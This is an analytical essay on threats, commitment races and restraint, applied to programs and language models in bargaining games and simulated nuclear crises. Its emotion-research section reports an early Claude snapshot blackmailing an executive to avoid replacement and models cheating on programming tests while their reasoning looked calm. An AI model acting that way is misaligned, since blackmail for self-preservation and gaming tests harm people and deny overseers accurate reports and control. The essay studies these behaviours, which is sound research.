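Arkin's governor would not help a government that wanted to threaten a city. Retaliation against a city would kill mostly innocent people, so a working governor would block it, and an enemy who could read the code would know the threat was empty. This is Kavka's paradox again, with a program in place of the virtuous leader. To make the threat credible, the government would have to remove the governor.

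### The race to commit first

A program that punishes every grab earns the threatener 13 dollars only if the target can still respond to it. Suppose the target can also choose a program, either one that shares whenever a grab would be punished or one that grabs regardless. The threatener can choose a program that punishes every grab, or one that spares a target whose program grabs regardless, since punishing him couldn't change what he does.

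| | Her program punishes every grab | Her program spares a target who grabs regardless |
|---|---|---|
| **His program shares if a grab would bring punishment** | He gets 7, she gets 13 | He gets 7, she gets 13 |
| **His program grabs regardless** | Both get 0 | He gets 17, she gets 3 |

If he publishes his program first and it grabs no matter what, she does better to spare him and keep 3 dollars. If she publishes first and her program punishes every grab, he does better to share. Each therefore wants to commit first. If both rush to commit without checking what the other has done, both end up with nothing. When each side commits blindly in half of all games, independently of the other, this happens in a quarter of them.

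Daniel Kokotajlo, an American researcher who writes about the future of AI, described the general danger in *The Commitment Races Problem* (2019). A player who stops to think may find that the other has already committed, so both are under pressure to commit before they understand the situation. Knowing more can also leave a player worse off. A threatener who would sensibly spare an already committed target is better off believing she won't look at his commitment, or will ignore it.

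Angry people can get into such races too, and a target who takes offence at a threat may grab out of spite. But nobody has to get angry to launch a program, so a race between programs could be over before anyone had examined the other side's code. The race would also encourage people to use programs they haven't tested properly, and the threatener gains even from a very unreliable one. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) found that in simulated nuclear crises between language models, high credibility on both sides sped up conflict instead of deterring it.

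### Putting restraint back

A programmer can build in some of the restraint that people get from cooling off and feeling compassion. Suppose the program always detects a real grab, but also mistakenly detects one in 10% of the games in which the target shared. The table compares several designs, assuming that the target knows how the program works and cares only about average earnings in dollars.

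| Design | Average from sharing | Average from grabbing | Target's choice | Money destroyed per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always destroys everything | 6.30 | 0 | Shares | 2.00 |
| Waits, and the owner cancels nine mistakes in ten and one real punishment in five | 6.93 | 3.40 | Shares | 0.20 |
| Always destroys 70 per cent of the money | 6.51 | 5.10 | Shares | 1.40 |
| Destroys everything seven times in ten | 6.51 | 5.10 | Shares | 1.40 |
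| Destroys everything five times in ten | 6.65 | 8.50 | Grabs | 10.00 |

A delay clause makes the program wait before it acts, so that someone can look for a mistake. It weakens deterrence if the owner can also cancel punishments that the target has earned. In the example, the target grabs if he expects the owner to relent more than about two times in five. A ten-minute wait cut rejections of the worst offers in the ultimatum game by two thirds, so an owner who can cancel could easily relent that often. She can avoid this by giving up the general power to cancel and letting the program stop only if a second, independent source shows that there was no grab.

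The clause could instead give the target time to return the money. This would weaken deterrence only a little, since a target who grabs the money and then returns it ends up with the same 7 dollars as one who shared. But it would let him find out at no risk whether the program is real.

Delay is harder to arrange for nuclear retaliation, because a country that waits after an attack may lose the weapons it meant to retaliate with. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that nuclear states strengthen their ability to strike back after an attack, because a state that can safely wait has less reason to automate retaliation.

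Limited retaliation makes the punishment smaller. Hao, Shi and colleagues (2021) studied it in *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games*, where players can revise their choices at random moments before a deadline and only the final choices count. In their strategy, both players follow a cooperative plan. If either departs from it, both stop cooperating for a fixed fraction of the time remaining and then return to the plan. If that fraction is a quarter and an hour remains, the punishment lasts 15 minutes. It still hurts, because a player's last chance to revise may fall within those 15 minutes.

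Earlier strategies for these games never forgave, so one mistake ended cooperation for good. In simulations, Hao and colleagues found that limited retaliation worked better. They also warn that punishment can be too mild to deter. In the deterrence game, destroying less than 59 per cent of the money makes grabbing worthwhile, even if the program never makes a mistake.

Random leniency keeps the full punishment but makes it less likely. For a target who looks only at averages, a program that destroys everything seven times in ten is as strong a deterrent as one that always destroys 70 per cent. A target who dislikes risk would fear the random version more, because he could lose everything. However, the threatener has to show that she can't influence the draw. If she could, she would have a reason to announce after every grab that the target had been lucky.

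Both kinds of leniency use up the margin that certainty provides. Above the threshold, a target who knows the odds is still deterred, but one who underestimates them may now grab. Below the threshold, deterrence collapses and far more money is wasted than under the harshest design, as the last row of the table shows.

A more unusual proposal redirects the threat to something that doesn't matter. Tobias Baumann, a researcher who works on reducing severe future suffering, suggested it for AI systems that others might try to blackmail. The target's side gives its program a substitute goal, or surrogate goal, such as keeping a worthless token safe. The program has to treat a threat to the token exactly as it would treat a threat to the money, so it still shares when the token is threatened. If the punishment happens anyway, because of a mistake or a collision between commitments, it destroys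 the token and leaves the 20 dollars intact.

This doesn't weaken deterrence as long as the program really gives the token that weight and the threatener can confirm it. She may prefer it, because destroying the token doesn't cost her 3 dollars. But the target would lose nothing if the token were destroyed, so he has a motive to install a program that only appears to give it that weight, then take the money and keep 17 dollars. A threatener who can't inspect his program would do better to keep threatening the money.

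## Anger and punishment when one side is a language model

A language model is also a program, but its behavior comes from training instead of a written rule such as "destroy the money after a grab". Developers first train it to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing, then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, to reply as a helpful assistant. The first stage might lead a model to punish a grab, because wronged people in that writing often refuse insulting offers and take revenge. The second might lead it to accept the loss, because helpful assistants are accommodating.

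A model also has no money to lose. The 3 dollars it would give up by punishing are a number in its instructions, and it treats them as a cost only if training has led it to. Its threat can still be credible if it reliably punishes and the target can find this out beforehand.

### Paying to punish for a stranger

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) had four models and 1,159 adults play a game in which one player divides 30 points with another, either evenly or keeping as many as 20. An onlooker with 10 points can then take away all the divider's points by giving up a set number of her own, which varies from 0 to 9. The other player gets nothing back. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and o3-mini and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. The researchers ran each model 1,017 times, each time with a description of one of the human participants, for a total of 4,068 simulated players.

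The models punished more often than people did, with odds about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for R1. People punished more as the split became more unequal. The models mostly accepted an even split but punished at a high rate when it was 16 points to 14, and that rate hardly changed as the split worsened to 20 and 10. The models were also less sensitive to the cost of punishing. People punished less as it rose, while GPT-3.5 punished more.

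A threat would be stronger if the threatener didn't care what punishment cost. Making punishment expensive deterred most of the threateners at Virginia Tech, but it would be less effective against a model that punishes at almost any price. In this respect, the models came closer than people to the temper that Frank's theory requires.

The jump at 16 to 14 is less useful. Suppose an onlooker punishes every uneven split with the same probability. The divider earns 15 points from an even split, and if he cheats he does best to take 20, because the risk is the same as for 16. He divides evenly if the chance of punishment is above 25 per cent, but below that he has no reason to stop at 16. A divider who has misjudged the model, or has already committed to cheating, will also take as much as he can. Human onlookers would give him a reason to take less.

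The onlooker in this game had not lost anything or threatened anyone, so the experiment shows that these models would give up points to enforce a norm, which is only part of what someone making a threat has to do.

### Asking a model how it feels

The players also rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were on a grid, once after seeing the split and again after deciding. Liu and colleagues asked for numbers so that the models would rely less on stock phrases from their training text. In every model except GPT-3.5, unpleasant feelings went with punishment more closely than they did in people (the correlations ran from −0.44 to −0.73, against −0.19 for people). A high price for punishing weakened the influence of emotion on people's decisions but strengthened it in o3-mini and R1, two reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

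A correlation can't show that feelings affected the decision, so Liu and colleagues also ran the game without asking for ratings. Asking for ratings roughly doubled the odds that people or o3-mini would punish, and raised R1's odds more than fivefold. People also punished more after rating their feelings than after solving a maths problem on the same kind of grid, so the extra task alone doesn't explain the increase.

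Liu and colleagues conclude that the models use something like emotion to make decisions, and that this link can't simply come from patterns in their training text. The first conclusion may be right, but the second doesn't follow from the experiment. A language model's next words depend on the whole conversation so far, including its own answers. Once it has reported a very unpleasant feeling about a split, it becomes more likely to punish, because people who write that they are furious often act on it. Asking the model how it feels could therefore increase punishment even if nothing in the model resembled anger beforehand.

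The mood ratings after punishing need the same caution. Compared with accepting, punishing improved reported mood more in three of the models than in people. This resembles the relief people expect from revenge but, as Carlsmith and his colleagues found, often don't get.

The two reasoning models were more sensitive to cost than the other two, and Liu and colleagues compare this to how children learn to balance fairness against cost. Four models are too few to establish such a trend, and all four are old by late 2026, the newest being a version of R1 released in May 2025.

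### Sadness, disgust and a well-known game

Someone who wants a model to punish could also try to give it an emotion. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tried to do this with prompts that told the model to take on a feeling, and with steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity while it runs. They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, which had to accept or reject unfair offers in ultimatum games with pots of 5 to 15 dollars.

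Sadness and disgust both made Qwen3 reject more offers, as they do in people, and most of the other models changed in the same direction. Tak and colleagues didn't test anger in this game. In legal cases, anger led Qwen3 to favour harsher punishment, but in some models the effect shrank or reversed if they answered without reasoning first. Anger often led models to recommend more public assistance for people in hardship, whereas angry people recommend less. Tak and colleagues suggest that the pattern they call anger may include moral outrage or even compassion, so an "angry" model may not behave like an angry person.

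They also give a reason to discount the ultimatum results. The game is so widely studied that a model's training data probably covers how emotions affect it. If that data includes the finding that sad people reject more offers, a model prompted to be sad can reproduce it, much as the actress in the angry-face experiment could follow a script.

The strength of an induced emotion is also hard to control. A prompt for mild fear almost entirely stopped Qwen3 from gambling, whatever the odds. Steering produced milder and more humanlike changes, but less reliably, and strong steering made the model less responsive to the payoffs. An owner who wanted a model angry enough to punish a grab, but not so angry that it destroyed the money regardless, would have trouble with either method. Without an induced emotion, the reasoning models mostly chose whichever was worth more on average, the gamble or the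 certain sum. A model that played the deterrence game this way would accept every grab.

### What newer models would refuse

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models for the smallest share they would accept in an ultimatum game. They asked each question 50 times, in a fresh conversation each time, and used pots from 10 to 10,000 dollars. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the proposer was either a person or another AI. The average answer ranged from 0.23 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 46.7 per cent for Mistral 7B.

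A grab in the deterrence game leaves the threatener with 15 per cent of the money. The table shows which models would refuse a share of that size, according to the lines Araujo and Uhlig fitted to the answers.

| Model | Smallest share accepted, 10 dollars | Smallest share accepted, 10,000 dollars | Refuses 15 per cent of |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller version) | 24 per cent | 4 per cent | 10 dollars only |
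| Gemma 3 | 20 per cent | 3 per cent | 10 dollars only |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2 per cent | 0.2 per cent | neither |
| Llama 3.2 | 43 per cent | 29 per cent | both |
| Llama 3.3 | 6 per cent | 14 per cent | neither |
| Mistral 7B | 46 per cent | 47 per cent | both |

Suppose a target knows that the threatener is one of these six models, but not which one. With 10 dollars at stake, four of the six would refuse, so he puts the chance of punishment at 67 per cent and shares. With 10,000 dollars at stake, only two would refuse, so he grabs. The comparison is rough because the averages hide some variation and refusing an offer isn't the same as punishing a grab. But it shows how much the threat depends on details the target may not know.

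Who is playing can matter as much as the stakes. In the fitted estimates, as the stakes rose from 10 to 10,000 dollars, the smallest share Llama 3.3 would accept rose from about 2 per cent to about half when it played for itself against another AI, but fell from about 7 per cent to almost nothing when it advised a person facing an AI. The models' explanations are a poor guide to such changes. When proposing splits, many kept talking about fairness while moving away from even splits, and some appealed to "tit-for-tat" although the game had only one round.

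Araujo and Uhlig's models never had an actual offer to refuse. The timing of the decision matters for people and may matter for models too. Five of the six models were small enough to run on a laptop, so the results may be weak evidence about the strongest systems.

### People's anger at machines

A person may also want to threaten a machine. Gröndal and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rejected unfair offers much less often when they believed a computer had made them. The frustration model can explain this, because an angry player in the model resents the money the other player keeps. If a computer takes the 17 dollars and nobody will ever spend them, the threatener has nothing to resent, so she keeps her 3 dollars however hot-tempered she is.

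People who might be tempted to have machines take things for them could still be punished, because a machine's owner usually wants to keep what it takes. In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, but gave up more money when a person would receive the algorithm's earnings.

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an online study of 3,552 people in which ChatGPT made decisions for real participants, who received the proceeds. People demanded an average of 4.17 when ChatGPT made the offer and 4.12 when a person did, where an even split would be 5. The difference is statistically significant but tiny. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) cites an experiment by Borthakur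 and others in which people were more likely to refuse unfair offers from an AI than from a person, and reported more negative feelings about them.

The older finding therefore doesn't seem to hold for language models that act for somebody. This may be because a person now gets the money, or because people have come to see a chatbot as something that can insult them. The newer experiments differ from the older ones in both respects, so they can't separate the two explanations. A person's threat against someone else's model seems about as credible as a threat against its owner. Participants behaved much as they did towards people when Dvorak and colleagues left them unsure whether they faced a person or ChatGPT.

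A threat also has to affect what the machine does. As proposers, most of Araujo and Uhlig's models gave a lot of weight to the risk of rejection. Llama 3.2 offered 68 per cent of the money on average and Mistral 62 per cent, though nobody had threatened to reject a lower offer. Mistral once advised a person to keep 1 dollar out of 10 and give 9 to another AI.

GPT-5 mini has the opposite problem. It offered 7.5 per cent on average, often on the grounds that a rational responder accepts anything above zero. If people refuse offers below a quarter, as Araujo and Uhlig assume, someone who followed its advice when bargaining with another person would lose about nine tenths of what he could have earned. A proposer who doesn't expect anger won't raise the offer to avoid an angry refusal, and both sides get nothing if the responder refuses.

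People may also take less notice of a model's readiness to punish than of a person's. Dvorak and colleagues found that proposers offered 4.53 on average when ChatGPT would decide whether to accept, and 4.81 when a person would. The proposers may have expected ChatGPT to refuse less often, or they may have cared less about treating it fairly, as they reported afterwards. People don't seem to think it's wrong for a model to punish. Niszczota and Antoniou paid about 1,500 Americans to guess how most others would judge a rejection, and participants guessed that others would find rejecting a low offer no less acceptable from a language model than from a person.

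### A model's temper as a commitment device

A commitment device works only if the target knows about it and the threatener can't get out of it. A model can more easily meet the first condition than a person because its responses can be easier to predict. Araujo and Uhlig had planned to ask each question 100 times, but settled on 50 because the answers varied so little. A target with the same model and instructions could run his own copy, show it a grab and see what it did, which he couldn't do with an angry person.

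But the target needs the exact instructions, because a different sum of money, another kind of opponent, a question about feelings or a line telling the model to be sad can all change how readily it punishes. The target may also be able to write to the model and try to talk it out of punishing him, as he would with a person.

The owner can back out more easily. She can rewrite the instructions after the grab, so the threat still depends on her own temper. She can also open a new conversation that doesn't mention the grab, which leaves the model nothing to punish. Waiting wouldn't have the same effect, because people in the ultimatum experiments cooled off in ten minutes, but a model that reads the same conversation a month later has no reason to be calmer.

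A direct test would have a model announce a punishment, let the target grab, and then require the model to decide whether to punish, with instructions and costs varied between runs. Liu and colleagues' models punished without first making a threat, and Araujo and Uhlig's named a minimum without having to enforce it. Announcing a threat might make a model more likely to carry it out, since its own earlier words influence what it does next. The models punished more after rating their feelings, which is consistent with this, though stating an emotion is different from stating a plan.

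The owner could close these loopholes by publishing the model and its instructions, preventing changes to either, and ensuring that the model is always given a record of what happened. She would then have a program that punishes grabs, but it would be much more complicated than a one-line rule and harder for the target to check. A model would be worth the trouble only if the threat required judgement, for example about whether a grab was an accident. Schelling warned against relying on judgement, and a target who can rehearse his excuses on a copy of the model has even more reason to hope for leniency.

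## Whether language models hold back

People who want to punish often don't, because they cool down, pity the target or would feel guilty. A fixed program holds back only if somebody programs it to. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people who relent and people who take revenge, so a model might hold back without being told to. The models in the last section punished readily, but only by taking points from a player in a game. Researchers have also looked for restraint inside a model and in simulated crises where more is at stake.

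### Emotion patterns and a blackmail test

*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched Claude Sonnet 4.5 for internal patterns that correspond to emotions. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "proud", and had the model write short stories in which characters felt each one. They then fed the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes text. For each word, they identified the pattern of activity typical of its stories. They could then measure how strong that pattern was when the model read or wrote something else, and could strengthen or weaken it, a technique called steering.

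The patterns respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user said he had taken a dose of Tylenol and asked for advice. As the researchers raised the stated dose to a life-threatening level, the fear pattern grew stronger and the calm pattern grew weaker. The anger pattern grew stronger when a user asked for help getting young, low-income customers who already spent heavily to use a product more, a response that resembles anger on a stranger's behalf.

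Anthropic's researchers found that the patterns come from the first stage of training, on human text, but that the second stage, which trains the model to be an assistant, affects how strongly they appear. In this model, the second stage strengthened "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" and weakened intense patterns such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". Assistant training may therefore make a model less prone to something like an outburst.

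In the blackmail test, the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Alex can threaten to reveal the affair unless he cancels the plan. Carrying out the threat would not save Alex, because Alex could no longer use the affair to pressure him.

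Without steering, an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22 per cent of runs across a set of similar scenarios. The released model rarely does this. The researchers then steered the snapshot with several of the patterns.

| Pattern | Change | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Desperation | Strengthened | Blackmailed more often |
| Calm | Strengthened | Blackmailed less often |
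| Calm | Weakened | Gave extreme responses, such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH" |
| Nervousness | Weakened | Blackmailed more often |
| Anger | Moderately strengthened | Blackmailed more often |
| Anger | Greatly strengthened | Revealed the affair to the whole company |

This is better evidence than the mood ratings in *Outraged AI*, where asking a model how it felt may itself have increased punishment. Here the researchers changed a pattern inside the model and its behaviour changed. But the patterns came from stories, so strengthening the one for desperation may make the model write what a desperate character would do next. Anthropic's researchers compare the model to a method actor and say their results don't show whether it feels anything.

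Very angry people can give up their leverage in the same way. Suppose a clerk knows a secret that would do his boss $20 of harm if revealed. Keeping his job is worth $10 to him, and he thinks a threat has a 60% chance of saving it. Using the secret, whether to threaten her or to harm her, costs him $8 in risk and shame. As in the earlier inequality, A is the amount he would pay to take a dollar from his boss. If he threatens her and reveals the secret when she refuses, his expected gain is 6 + 8A − 8. If he reveals it immediately, his gain is 20A − 8. He therefore does nothing if A is below 0.25, blackmails her if A is between 0.25 and 0.5, and reveals the secret immediately if A is above 0.5.

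The numbers are invented, and the model may not be doing any calculation like this. But the example shows why more anger strengthens a threat only up to a point. Beyond that point, the target gains nothing by giving in, as with extreme hatred in the deterrence game.

Nervousness held the model back in this test. In people, nervousness usually means worrying about what will happen to you, so it belongs with the cost c in the inequality, whereas compassion and guilt grow with the harm. A restraint that doesn't grow with the harm would matter less as the harm increased. The test concerned one man's secret, so it can't show whether a nervous model would hesitate more before hurting a million people than before hurting one.

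A model's tone can also mislead. In another test, Anthropic's researchers gave the model programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Weakening calm increased cheating and produced outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Strengthening desperation increased cheating just as much, but the model's written reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical. Someone threatened by such a model could not tell from its messages how close it was to acting. The researchers warn that training models not to express emotion may only teach them to hide these patterns, and they suggest monitoring the patterns directly.

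### Nuclear crises in which nobody conceded

Payne, a professor at King's College London, had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

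Eight of the actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one. The mildest move any model made was to return to the starting line, which happened 45 times, in about 7 per cent of choices. The models backed off only by using less violence. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield.

Threats seldom made an opponent back off. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, from raising the alert to launching missiles, for which he could see the opponent's next move. The opponent de-escalated after 25 per cent of them, and after 18 per cent of those that reached tactical nuclear use. The few threats that worked came mostly from players that had already shown they would act.

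Claude's and GPT-5.2's actions matched their announcements 72 to 75 per cent of the time, and Gemini's did half the time. Claude's reliability depended on how far the crisis had escalated.

| Level of Claude's action | Did what it announced | Did less | Did more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84 per cent | 13 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Middle | 27 per cent | 3 per cent | 70 per cent |
| High | 40 per cent | 0 per cent | 60 per cent |

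At Virginia Tech, most threateners who had sent a threat accepted the grab when it came. Claude, by contrast, usually did more than it had announced once a crisis became serious, so a target who treated its announcements as the worst it would do would have been badly wrong. The figures for language models compare an announced move with the move made on the same turn, so they don't measure how often a model carried out a conditional threat after the opponent had ignored it.

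GPT-5.2 showed the most restraint. In games without a deadline, it usually announced restrained moves and then made them. It lost all of these games against the other two models, which learned that they could safely escalate. They had the same reason to press on as a target who knows that the threatener is merciful.

GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline. Its typical highest move rose from nuclear posturing in games without a deadline to just above the level of threatening an all-out strike in games with one. In one game, it mostly held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack on the next. In another game that ended the same way, Gemini had written that its opponent's record of "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but it still predicted a threat rather than an attack.

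Even then, GPT-5.2 showed some restraint. It tried to limit its strikes to military targets and never chose all-out nuclear war, though random accidents built into the simulation twice escalated its chosen action to that level. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 learned restraint when people rated its answers during training, and that a deadline can override it, but he notes that nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

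### What the game rewarded

The rules of Payne's simulation discourage concessions. On each turn, the side that used more force gains territory in proportion to the difference, and a side wins outright once its lead is large enough. A player who concedes while the other escalates loses ground at once, and the rules don't reward sparing lives. The models may therefore have made no concessions because they were trying to win, as people do in board war games, so their play may not show that they would refuse to back down in a real crisis.

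The models' roles also encouraged escalation. One leader was cautious but anxious about looking weak, and the other was cunning, unpredictable and willing to take large risks. In some scenarios, the aggressor was told that the opportunity might not come again. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in both roles. GPT-5.2 and Gemini also behaved very differently with the same instructions, which is good evidence that the roles don't explain everything, though it doesn't show what any of the models would have done without a role.

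Payne also acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios they came with. With 21 games, a few unusual ones could change the results, and he expected newer models to replace these three soon.

Payne suggests that the models may lack the horror that helps to stop people from using nuclear weapons. They usually discussed such weapons as tools, as Roger Fisher feared a president would when approving "SIOP Plan One". But the options had names like "Limited Nuclear Use", and the fear pattern Anthropic identified responded strongly to something as simple as a number of pills. The models might have chosen differently if the options had described the people who would die, but Payne's experiment didn't test this.

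### Asked for a single decision

Models look more restrained when they have one decision to make and no score to win. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. The researchers, from the American think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the AI company Scale AI, turned the scenarios into 9,514 questions by changing the country in charge and adding sentences to the text. They put each question to each model five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

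In half of the scenarios, the model had to recommend how far a nuclear-armed country should go in a crisis. The options were no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The models recommended one of the nuclear options in 8 per cent (ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu) to 23 per cent (GLM, another Chinese model) of answers. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear answers were threats. Of all the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation most often, in 58 per cent of answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent.

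Part of the gap between the 1.9 per cent rate and the nuclear strikes in 20 of Payne's 21 games arises because his players had many more chances to use nuclear weapons. His games averaged about 16 turns, with two choices per turn. If each choice carried an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games would include at least one strike. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the rules, roles and models, and from the way one strike provokes another.

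Small changes to a question also changed the answers. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three of them chose such options more often when the text added that the country's survival was at risk and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. In another study that Jensen and colleagues cite, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese rather than English.

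Repeating the same question often produced different answers. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and no more than three agreed on about a third. Araujo and Uhlig's bargaining models were much more consistent, so a model's predictability seems to depend on what it has to decide.

This affects a target who wants to rehearse on a copy of the threatener's model. In the deterrence game, five rehearsals without a punishment would be enough to tempt him. He could then be 95 per cent confident that the chance of punishment was below about 45 per cent, and he only needs it to be below 59 per cent. But if retaliation would make him lose a hundred times what he hoped to gain, as in the nuclear example earlier, he would want the same confidence that the chance was below 1 per cent. That would take about 300 rehearsals without a single launch, so a model that usually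 holds back could still deter him.

Jensen and colleagues don't treat the milder answer as the correct one, because a threat may sometimes be appropriate. They also note that governments would not have these systems choose from a fixed list of options. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, have now said in some form that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A model is therefore more likely to influence such a decision through advice than to make it.

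There is little evidence on how human players compare. Max Lamparth and others had models and national-security experts play the same simulated crisis between the United States and China, which offered no nuclear options. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say only that models can be more aggressive and that small changes to the scenario affected their behavior. Payne also says the models couldn't represent meaningful differences between opponents. That is a serious weakness if restraint depends on judging whether an offender is likely to offend again.

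### Asking a model to calm things down

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter aimed to make a model less aggressive without retraining it. They adapted an earlier war game by Juan-Pablo Rivera and others, in which eight imaginary countries, all played by the same model, chose from 27 actions over 14 days. In the original study, all the models tended to escalate, and a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on people's ratings escalated most. This fits Payne's suspicion that such training teaches restraint.

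Elbaum and Panter chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to control. They tried lowering its temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. They also tried instructing it to write down private thoughts before acting, either about balancing its aims against the risks or about ways to de-escalate. They ran each version ten times and scored the actions for severity.

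| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38 per cent |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48 per cent |
| Thinks about balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | 28 per cent |
| Thinks about de-escalating | 2.76 | 57 per cent |

The standard version averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per country per game, or about six over all ten games. When the model had to think about de-escalation, there were none. Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation to keep in mind reduced the score by only 8 per cent. Telling the model to work out how to calm the crisis therefore helped much more than giving it general advice.

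Elbaum and Panter conclude that it is too early to call for restrictions on using these models in national security. Their results show that a user can make a model more restrained with fewer than 50 words of instructions. But a user can also undo the effect by leaving those words out or adding different ones. Someone making a threat has a reason to leave them out if she wants the target to believe her. Elbaum and Panter also tested only one model, in a scenario that began peacefully, and didn't measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims. GPT-5.2's losses suggest that restraint may be a disadvantage if the other side doesn't have the same instructions.

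Lowering the temperature probably works in a different way. At a high temperature, a model more often picks words to which it assigns a low probability, so it will choose severe actions more often if they are among the unlikely ones. A low temperature therefore makes the model safer only if its most likely answer is mild. If that answer is to launch, a low temperature would make a launch more likely.

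### Steering toward forgiveness

An owner could also try to change the model itself. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, did this with Qwen 2.5-7B, a small Chinese model. They recorded its internal activity while it gave forgiving answers to moral dilemmas and while it gave unforgiving ones, and took the average difference as the pattern for forgiveness. They then added this pattern at one point in the model's processing while it played:

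steered activity = normal activity + β × pattern

A positive β steers the model towards forgiveness, a negative β steers it away, and a β of zero leaves it unchanged. In one of the games, the other player had already betrayed the model's trust. In another the model could pay to punish, and in a third it chose a partner. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated how forgiving the answers were.

When Sun and Zhang steered the model towards forgiveness, the ratings rose in every game, but its choices in those three games became less forgiving. In the trust game, the model decided how many dollars to send to the player who had betrayed it. With strong steering, it wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent only around 30 dollars out of 100 as a cautious first step. Without steering, it tended to express sympathy for the other player's difficulties and point out what it might gain by investing.

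The method can change choices as intended. When Sun and Zhang used it to make the model more generous, the average gift in a simple giving game rose from 15 dollars to as much as 55. Forgiveness may be harder to steer because answers about forgiving someone also mention what that person did. The pattern might therefore have kept attention on the betrayal, as writing about their feelings did for the students who stayed ready to punish. Sun and Zhang didn't test this explanation.

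The results come from one small model, and the same outside model helped build the pattern and then judged the answers. Still, they give a target good reason not to trust a threatener's model just because it sounds forgiving. An owner who wants a gentler model might get gentler language and harsher punishments, so she would have to measure how often it punishes.

Sun and Zhang also found a partly separate pattern for what the language model expects of other players. In the frustration model, a person's anger depends on what she expected, so someone might be able to reduce a language model's punishments by lowering its expectations without making it more forgiving. Nobody knows yet whether a language model punishes a grab more harshly when it expected better from the other player. Testing this would require steering its expectations, letting the other player grab, and counting the punishments.

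### Does a model cool down?

The restraint these studies found came from a model's training, its instructions or its situation. None of them made a provoked model wait and then tested whether it would still punish.

Some results that look like cooling have other explanations. In Anthropic's programming tests, the desperation pattern grew stronger after each failure and subsided once a cheating solution passed. It subsided because the problem was solved, whereas an angry person can calm down while the problem remains. Anthropic also found that the patterns mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current text rather than a lasting mood. If the model writes about an angry character, the anger pattern reflects the character's anger and may disappear when the story ends.

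Payne's players did lose track of old offences, because he programmed their memory to weight recent moves heavily and let distant ones fade. He made an exception for cases where an opponent had gone far beyond what it had announced, which the players continued to remember. They forgave small offences with time and held grudges about large ones because Payne had programmed them to do both.

The ten-minute delay in the ultimatum game could be adapted for a model. After the target grabs, an experimenter could add unrelated questions, as Grimm and Mengel did, before asking the model whether to punish. A second group of runs could use the same amount of text to discuss the grab, and a third could state that a month had passed. If unrelated questions reduced punishment, the model might be giving less weight to earlier parts of the conversation. If a stated month did so, the model might be copying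 how people in its training text behave after a month. Either result would still matter, because a target who could write to the model could change the subject or claim that a month had passed.
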